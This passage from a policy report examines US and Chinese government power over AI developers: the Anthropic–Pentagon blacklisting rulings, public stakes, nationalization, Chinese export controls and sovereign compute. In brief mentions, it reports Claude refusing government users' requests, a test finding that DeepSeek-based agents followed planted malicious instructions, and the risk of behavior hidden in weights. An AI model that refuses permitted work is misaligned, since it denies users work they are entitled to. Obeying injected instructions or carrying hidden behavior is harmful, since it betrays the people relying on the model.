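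The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

Blacklisting threatened Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon's business did. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Its revenue still grew quickly, but from March 26 a California judge's order blocked the measures challenged in that court, so the growth is weak evidence of how much harm an unrestrained blacklist would have done.

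### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The first, from 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology across the government and requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

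| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether hostile intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No | Yes |
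| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage by adversaries, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

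Lin also found procedural faults. Hegseth had not explained to Congress, as the law required, why milder measures would not work. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, which violated the company's right to due process.

Lin saw several signs that officials did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law for companies essential to national defense against Anthropic. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, though the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

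Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and the models had sometimes refused government users' requests. A recent disagreement over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas warned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

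Lin had examined the same incidents and considered them much less significant. The refusals on record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

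Much of the disagreement was about the meaning of a few words in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny" or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean simply controlling something skillfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as focusing on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

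Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the same list of verbs and the law's legislative history that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a supply-chain risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

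The phrase "any person" favors the majority, because Congress could have written "adversary," as it did in 2010. But "sabotage" and "maliciously" describe hostile acts, and courts usually read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. The majority's definition is also broad enough that officials could apply it to any developer, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

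The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin stressed that the Pentagon had accepted the company's restrictions for two years and raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

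Hegseth made the threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract, which supports the majority's view. But in his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The order to every agency and the attempted ban on dealings with contractors also went far beyond protecting military systems. The contract dispute probably explains why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, but anger at its public stance better explains the wider punishment.

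The rulings are compatible because they concern different measures. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contracts that supply those systems. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from other business with Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.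 United States Department of War*.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, had just accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said it had the same concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it addressed them differently. Its contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes and referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. OpenAI would also run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of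 Americans.

The difference matters most if the rules change. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. If one did, OpenAI's limit on weapons could loosen too, while the limit Anthropic wanted would have stayed the same. But OpenAI could see how its cloud models behaved, while Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Pentagon's systems. Amodei, who runs a direct competitor, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo published by The Information. He wrote it on the day the Pentagon cut Anthropic off.

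Competition between developers gave Hegseth much of his power. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to force developers to drop them. Some OpenAI and Google employees saw a common interest and, in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with the president, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to punish the original one in unrelated markets.

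### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get the military access to a model it wanted, which a blacklist would not provide. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept government orders for national defense and fill them before other orders. Willful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Trump used the law in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators.

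Presidents can also use the Defense Production Act to collect information. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The government has never used the act to force a developer to supply a model, so no judge has decided the limits of that power. An order for more of a service that Anthropic already sold would probably be the easiest to defend. An order to supply it without the usage policy would be harder to defend, because Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic could argue that the policy was one of those terms. Officials could reply that the company had negotiated a special policy for the military, so the terms were not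 regularly established.

An order to retrain Claude to remove its refusals would be the hardest to defend. Suppliers can reject orders for products they do not sell, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. The government would also depend on unwilling engineers to do difficult work well, and officials might not notice if the engineers did it badly. A court can check much more easily whether a factory delivered 10,000 ventilators than whether a developer made a model as capable as it could.

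### Government shareholdings

In August 2025, the Trump administration acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, buying 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid federal grants and $3.2 billion for a secure military chip program. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the deal, so the government immediately gained $1.9 billion on paper.

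The stake gave the government little control over Intel. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, which gives Intel's managers a reason to keep the factories.

Two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the administration received a single "golden share." The share carries no right to profits, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad.

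OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, would put 50% of leading AI firms under public ownership. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes. The table shows what each percentage would be worth in a company valued at $1 trillion.

| Stake | Share | Value in a $1 trillion company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
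| Intel | 9.9% | $99 billion | Acquired in August 2025 for $8.9 billion |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | $50 billion | No stake taken |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | $500 billion | Not law |

Giving the government a free stake would dilute existing shareholders, leaving each with a smaller part of the company. To give the government 5%, a company would issue one new share for every 19 that exist, reducing each investor's percentage by a twentieth. To give it 50%, the company would double its shares, halving each investor's percentage. At Anthropic, Amazon's 14.6% would fall to 13.9% if the government received 5%, and to 7.3% if it received 50%. Foreign investors such as Singapore's GIC would lose in the same proportion.

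### Security, revenue and legitimacy

Supporters of public ownership want it for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different kind of share. For security, the government needs votes or vetoes over decisions such as selling to a hostile state or moving research abroad. A golden share, which carries such vetoes, would be enough. A claim on profits or a small stake without votes would not serve this aim. The government can also pursue many security aims through export licenses and procurement rules, without owning anything.

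To raise revenue, the government needs a claim on profits but no voting rights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the Intel deal by arguing that taxpayers should get something in return for their grants, and Sanders also supported the deal. But such stakes can lose money. The government put about $50 billion into General Motors during the company's 2009 bankruptcy and lost more than $10 billion when it sold its shares, although its main aim had been to save jobs. Shares in AI developers are also risky. Anthropic, for example, still made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A tax on profits would raise revenue without making the government an investor, but not much while developers reinvest everything they earn.

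The argument from legitimacy is that AI firms built their models partly from people's writing and may take over much of their work, so the public should share in the gains and have a say. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a version of this in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Under his plan, large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and a national fund would distribute money and shares to all adults. This would give people income but little influence. Sanders's proposed 50% stake comes closer to giving them influence, but half the ordinary shares would not be enough at Anthropic, where the founders and an independent trust hold most of the voting power, so Congress would also have to change the voting rules.

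### Objections to public stakes

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, is among the opponents of government ownership. He had already ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the company's borrowing. Sacks said that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. If the government owned shares in a developer, it would have a reason to rescue the company instead of letting it fail.

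Critics also worry about conflicts of interest. An official deciding whether to release a dangerous model, approve a chip sale or award a military contract would know that the decision affected the value of the government's shares. If Washington owned shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would have a financial reason to favor OpenAI. Republican Senator Rand Paul called the Intel stake a step toward socialism.

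Supporters can answer some of these objections with careful design. The government could take the same percentage of every large developer and put the shares in an independent fund that can't vote them. This would remove most of the favoritism between American developers. But officials could still go easy on the whole industry, and the government would give up the influence that supporters of public control want.

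In a filing about its deal, Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales. An AI developer would face the same risk. Foreign hospitals and ministries already know that Washington can cut off their access to a model, and a government stake would give them another reason to see the developer as part of the American state.

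### Full nationalization

A president cannot seize an AI firm without authority from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do so without such authority. President Wilson had Congress's authorization when he took control of the railroads in December 1917, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920.

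Congress could pass a law to nationalize an AI firm, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fair value. Buying a company worth $1 trillion would cost about a seventh of a year's federal spending. The government would get the company's model weights, contracts and any chips it owned, but it could not make the researchers stay. Many developers rent their compute, so the government would have to keep paying the cloud companies or take over their data centers as well.

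### A state-led project or control without ownership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to surpass human ability at nearly everything and to give the leading country an overwhelming military advantage. He therefore argues that a start-up should not control it. In his view, private companies cannot protect their weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and their executives are not subject to the chain of command and checks that govern the military. He adds that the government may have to slow development at a dangerous moment, which is difficult while several companies are competing.

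Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. The government would not necessarily own the companies. They might join more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with the core researchers moving to a secure site. Private companies could still build civilian products with the technology.

The argument for a single project is strongest on security against theft, which companies struggle to fund and organize alone. It is weaker on checks and balances. The research group Forethought warned in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would concentrate power in very few hands, while competing companies at least limit one another. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern more concrete. In a single project, no rival developer could offer different terms, and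 an engineer who objected to a use would have nowhere else to do the same work.

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that Washington will instead gain control gradually while leaving the firms privately owned. Officials would combine measures such as security requirements, government access to models, limits on customers and influence over management, adding more as the technology became more dangerous. This is cheaper than buying the firms, and it preserves competition and private investment.

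So far, events in 2026 fit this prediction better than Aschenbrenner's. At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models. The companies kept their owners and profits but gave up some control over when they release models and to whom.

Control of this kind can grow without legislation. The rules on military use of AI now depend partly on what each developer negotiated and how badly the Pentagon wanted its model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should settle the questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons that underlie the Anthropic dispute. A law would bind all developers and defense secretaries equally, and no company would have to risk its business to keep a limit in place.

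## How does China treat its AI firms?

The evidence that the Chinese state can overrule China's AI firms whenever it wants is much stronger than the evidence that it owns them or runs their business. People often call these firms arms of the state, which could mean any of the three. By contrast, Washington has gained influence over American AI firms mostly without owning them.

### How the state influences companies

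The central government invests through large funds. The third phase of its semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. City governments invest too. In 2025, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai. Private spending on AI is larger. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the national AI fund.

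Officials can also take a golden share, a very small stake that carries special rights. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. In 2023, a fund linked to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. Company registers document both stakes. Both subsidiaries distribute news or video, so the main purpose was probably to supervise content. Outsiders can't see how often the state's directors object to a decision, or how often managers change their plans to avoid an objection.

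The Communist Party has its own organizations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for the organization's activities. In state-owned companies, managers must bring major decisions to the Party committee first. Private companies have no such legal duty, so a Party committee at an AI start-up doesn't show that the Party chooses its products.

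Security law gives the state more power than its shareholdings do. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization to support and cooperate with intelligence work. No public document shows that an AI developer has handed over data under this law, but a company that did so would probably have to keep it secret. American companies also receive secret demands for data, but they can challenge these in court, as Yahoo did in 2007, although it lost. A Chinese company would have much less chance of resisting.

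Regulators also use ordinary published rules. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration issued rules for AI services that imitate human personalities to sustain emotional relationships with users. Before the rules took effect on July 15, ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's biggest technology companies, shut down the features that let users create their own agents in Doubao and Qwen, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Qwen's users lost access to their old conversations.

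Companies also help shape the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that policy researchers at technology companies, along with mid-level officials, academics and journalists, influenced China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Party leaders' concerns about online content prompted these regulations but did not dictate the result. China still has no general AI law. Legislators included one in their work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

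The evidence is weakest for informal guidance. The Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, but most reports that officials told companies which chips to buy rely on unnamed sources. The reports of travel limits do too. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These reports are plausible, especially since Manus executives reportedly faced similar restrictions a year later, but nobody has published an order showing who is covered.

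### Private owners and foreign money

Chinese developers compete hard with one another. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and within hours Baidu made two of its models free. Companies following a single state plan would be unlikely to destroy one another's profits. But price wars are also common in Chinese industries that receive heavy state support, such as solar panels, so they do not show that the state is uninvolved.

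Many of these companies have foreign shareholders, although China limits foreign ownership of internet businesses. They get around the limits by using a variable interest entity. The founders register a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors buy its shares. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with a second Chinese company that holds the restricted licenses. Chinese citizens, often the founders, are the legal owners of this second company. Under the contracts, the second company passes its profits to the subsidiary, and its owners let the subsidiary vote their shares and give it the right to buy those shares if the law ever allows.

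Foreign investors therefore own a company that has contracts with the licensed business, not the business itself, and those contracts protect them only if Chinese courts are willing to enforce them. Yahoo and SoftBank, both investors in Alibaba, encountered the risks of this arrangement in 2011, when Yahoo disclosed that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, had moved to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said Chinese rules on payment licenses required the move. Yahoo, SoftBank and Alibaba later agreed on compensation.

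Beijing supervises companies that do most of their business in China, even if they are registered elsewhere, such as in the Cayman Islands. Since 2023, such companies have had to file with the Chinese securities regulator before listing abroad. The regulator looks at where a company earns its money and where its managers live, much as officials later did with Manus.

Foreigners can also buy Chinese AI shares in Hong Kong. Z.ai and its rival MiniMax listed there on consecutive days in January 2026. Z.ai raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, a larger foreign share than Nvidia's or Microsoft's. The two companies have different ties to the state. Z.ai has several city governments among its investors, and the US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025, accusing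 it of helping to modernize China's military.

### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Alibaba is a Cayman Islands company with shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, and a partnership of its managers nominates most of the board. The state has punished it severely. In November 2020, shortly after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, officials halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group, which would have raised at least $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Officials would have had less reason to punish a company that was already carrying out their wishes. But other founders learned from the episode that they could be punished for annoying regulators.

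In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify it.

Less is known about DeepSeek because it has never been a listed company. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and at first it took no outside investment. Officials took an intense interest in it after its models became famous, and Liang was among the entrepreneurs who met President Xi in February 2025. The most serious accusation came that June, when an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, but gave little evidence that outsiders could check. DeepSeek is now raising money too. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, puts its latest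 round at 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), based partly on industry expectations.

Moonshot looks most like an American start-up. Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, founded it in 2023 with private investment. Alibaba owned about 36% of Moonshot in early 2024 and develops competing models, much as Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. According to 荣, Moonshot has finished its last private funding round and plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

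None of the three is a state company, and each answers first to founders, managers or investors who want it to succeed commercially. But none could refuse a clear order from Beijing for long. "Arm of the state" describes what Beijing could make them do in a crisis better than it describes their daily business. A foreign government worried about a crisis may reasonably care more about what Beijing could make them do.

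### Why Chinese firms give their models away

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to release open-weight models. Many foreign customers will not send their data to a server in China, but they may run a Chinese model on their own machines. A developer short of chips can reach far more users if those users supply the computing power. Alibaba sells cloud services, so a free model can bring it paying customers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that giving work away also earned a company respect and helped it attract talented people.

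Outside developers also improve open models. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that outside developers had trained further, and found that the best of these matched or beat the originals in every size class, with the largest advantage among small models. The original developers can learn from those improvements without paying for the work.

The state has its own reasons for supporting openness. Jin and colleagues found three in Chinese policy documents: bringing more developers into a shared ecosystem, influencing technical standards, and relying less on foreign technology. The government's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of its national digital strategy, and at a major AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for more open-source development. In August, according to the research firm Trivium China, the Cyberspace Administration published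 a plan to help Chinese digital and AI companies compete abroad and to curb their bad behavior there.

Both sets of motives favor the same releases, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Commercial motives seem to be enough on their own, since Meta began releasing its Llama weights in 2023 without a government plan. Chinese companies also keep models closed when that suits them. Baidu defended closed models until 2025, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success, and then kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. If Beijing had ordered companies to be open, Baidu could not have done this. Official encouragement probably made openness safer and more prestigious for companies that already wanted it.

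Officials may also be having doubts. In July 2026, the Commerce Ministry reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of model weights, though Reuters could not verify the report. Trivium China said Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks, among other priorities.

### Foreign users and the House chairmen's report

American companies use these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's AI customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The maker of Cursor, a popular American coding tool, built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi.

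It is hard to measure how common this is. Jin and colleagues searched papers and patents for model names. Researchers at American companies often cited Chinese models in their papers, though somewhat less than American ones, but American patents hardly mentioned Chinese models. They suggest that patents understate the commercial use of Chinese models because companies avoid naming them in legal documents. Timing could also explain part of the gap, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and Chinese models became popular only recently.

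On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report calling American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as examples and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

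The danger depends on how a company uses the model. Chinese authorities could demand data the company sends to a service in China, but if it runs the weights on its own servers, the developer receives nothing. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give the government or company running them more control than a subscription to a closed model does, because no supplier can withdraw them. By this measure, an American company running Kimi depends less on Beijing than a foreign hospital subscribing to Claude depends on Washington.

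Running a model locally does not remove every risk. In September 2025, a US government testing center found that agents based on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often. A developer could also hide harmful behavior in the weights, and users might not find it. These risks are good reasons to keep untested models out of power grids and military systems, but weaker reasons to worry about a chatbot that helps travelers change a booking.

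### The draft controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalog (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

The catalog dates from 2001 and has two lists. Companies cannot export technologies on the prohibited list and need a license for those on the restricted list, as the ministry explained in July 2025. They can export everything else after registering the contract. The new draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. The prohibited ones include models trained on the most sensitive class of national data and certain agents built for defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and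 PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would also prohibit the export of methods for making AI generate malicious code.

Most leading models would fall under the restricted list, if any. According to 荣, the draft covers the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

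The first threshold, which matches the one in the abandoned American diffusion rule, would apply to few efficient models. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token (a piece of text), and DeepSeek trained it on about 22 tokens for each of the 671 billion, according to Grogan. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, or 3% of the threshold.

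The other two conditions cover more models. 荣 reports that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. A developer can count its model's parameters, but the model's ranking depends on who does the ranking and what competitors release, so the developer could need a license one month and not the next.

The official announcement exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This would exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. A company open-sourcing a restricted technology for the first time would get an automatic license, which a ministry spokesperson said would usually come as soon as the company applied. This is much easier than getting an ordinary license, but officials would still learn about the release in advance and could later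 make approval less automatic.

Export controls on closed models would depend mainly on whether the technology itself leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but according to Xinhua, the state news agency, use through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. A company that installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic license.

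Part of the policy has applied since October 16. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it. The last condition would require companies to register a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus before it closed. Companies must also register exports already under way, as a consultant at Sinolytics pointed out in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The ministries took comments until November 15 and do not appear to have published a final list since.

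The spokesperson said officials had consulted major companies before publishing the draft. The treatment of open-source releases suggests either that the companies had some influence or that officials never wanted strict limits. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the catalog could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

### Chinese and American controls compared

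| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Chip controls in force | Draft list, with registration already required |
| Chips | License to sell advanced chips to China | License to transfer advanced chip designs, but not to sell finished chips |
| Closed model weights | No general control since November 2026 | License to install the largest or most capable models abroad |
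| Access over the internet | No general rule, but an order cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Not covered |
| Open weights | Exempt even under the diffusion rule | Exempt once public, with automatic licenses for new releases |
| Data centers abroad | License to supply centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Automatic license for a Chinese company's own centers, but an ordinary one to transfer technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |
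| Foreign takeovers | Government can block them on security grounds | Government can block them on security grounds |

The two governments mostly protect different things. The United States controls chips that China lacks, often based on the customer's nationality, while China's draft protects designs and know-how developed in China, whoever the customer is. The ministry says the draft does not target any country, but it also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

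As written, China's draft would restrict ordinary foreign users less than the American order of June 2026, because it does not limit access over the internet. But written rules are a less reliable guide to what officials will do in China than in the United States. Anthropic was able to publicly refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue and win part of its case. Meta and Manus could not challenge their security review decision in court, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final.

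## What can countries without frontier AI firms do?

In June 2026, countries without a frontier AI firm lost access to two leading models overnight on another government's orders. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off so suddenly, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Gabriel Attal, a candidate to succeed Macron, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). The European Commission said more mildly that US controls "should not be discriminatory" and began assessing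 the effect on EU users, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

Many politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at foreigners. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagreed, noting that Americans lost the models too. It thought officials had probably used export controls because no other legal tool was available. That is a fair point about motive, but foreign users, such as a hospital in Lyon, lose access whatever the motive was.

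The immediate harm to Europe was small. AI Frontiers argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models could do most of the same work, and that European governments had not yet built the leading American models deeply into public services. The harm would grow with longer cutoffs and a wider gap between the best American models and the alternatives.

### Three ways to have compute

Governments that want to avoid another shutdown often promise "sovereign compute," which can mean several things. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips.

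Each kind of control protects against something different. A government can inspect, tax or seize a data center on its own territory. If a domestic company runs the center, a foreign government will find it harder to cut off the service or obtain the data. American authorities, for example, can use the 2018 CLOUD Act to demand data from American providers even when the servers are in Europe. Control over chip supply matters when the operator wants to expand or replace old equipment.

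The researchers counted the cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centers, of nine companies that together hold about 70% of the world cloud market: three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were spread across 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

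Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centers run by their own companies. Nvidia supplied most of the chips, so even the European companies depended on an American supplier.

A serious weakness of these counts is that a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), an earlier census by the same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, shows how misleading such counts can be. In October 2023, China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions that offered Nvidia's H100, then its best chip, were American. The census also found AI chips in four South American countries, but all were old V100s. By the later count, either the providers had retired those chips or the researchers had stopped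 including them.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) weights 775 data center projects outside the United States by how much companies invested in them, which partly corrects for size. By that measure, American companies operate 48% of the total. The table applies the three questions to four examples.

| Data centers | Territory | Operator | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's in Frankfurt | Germany | United States | United States |
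| OVHcloud's in France | France | France | United States |
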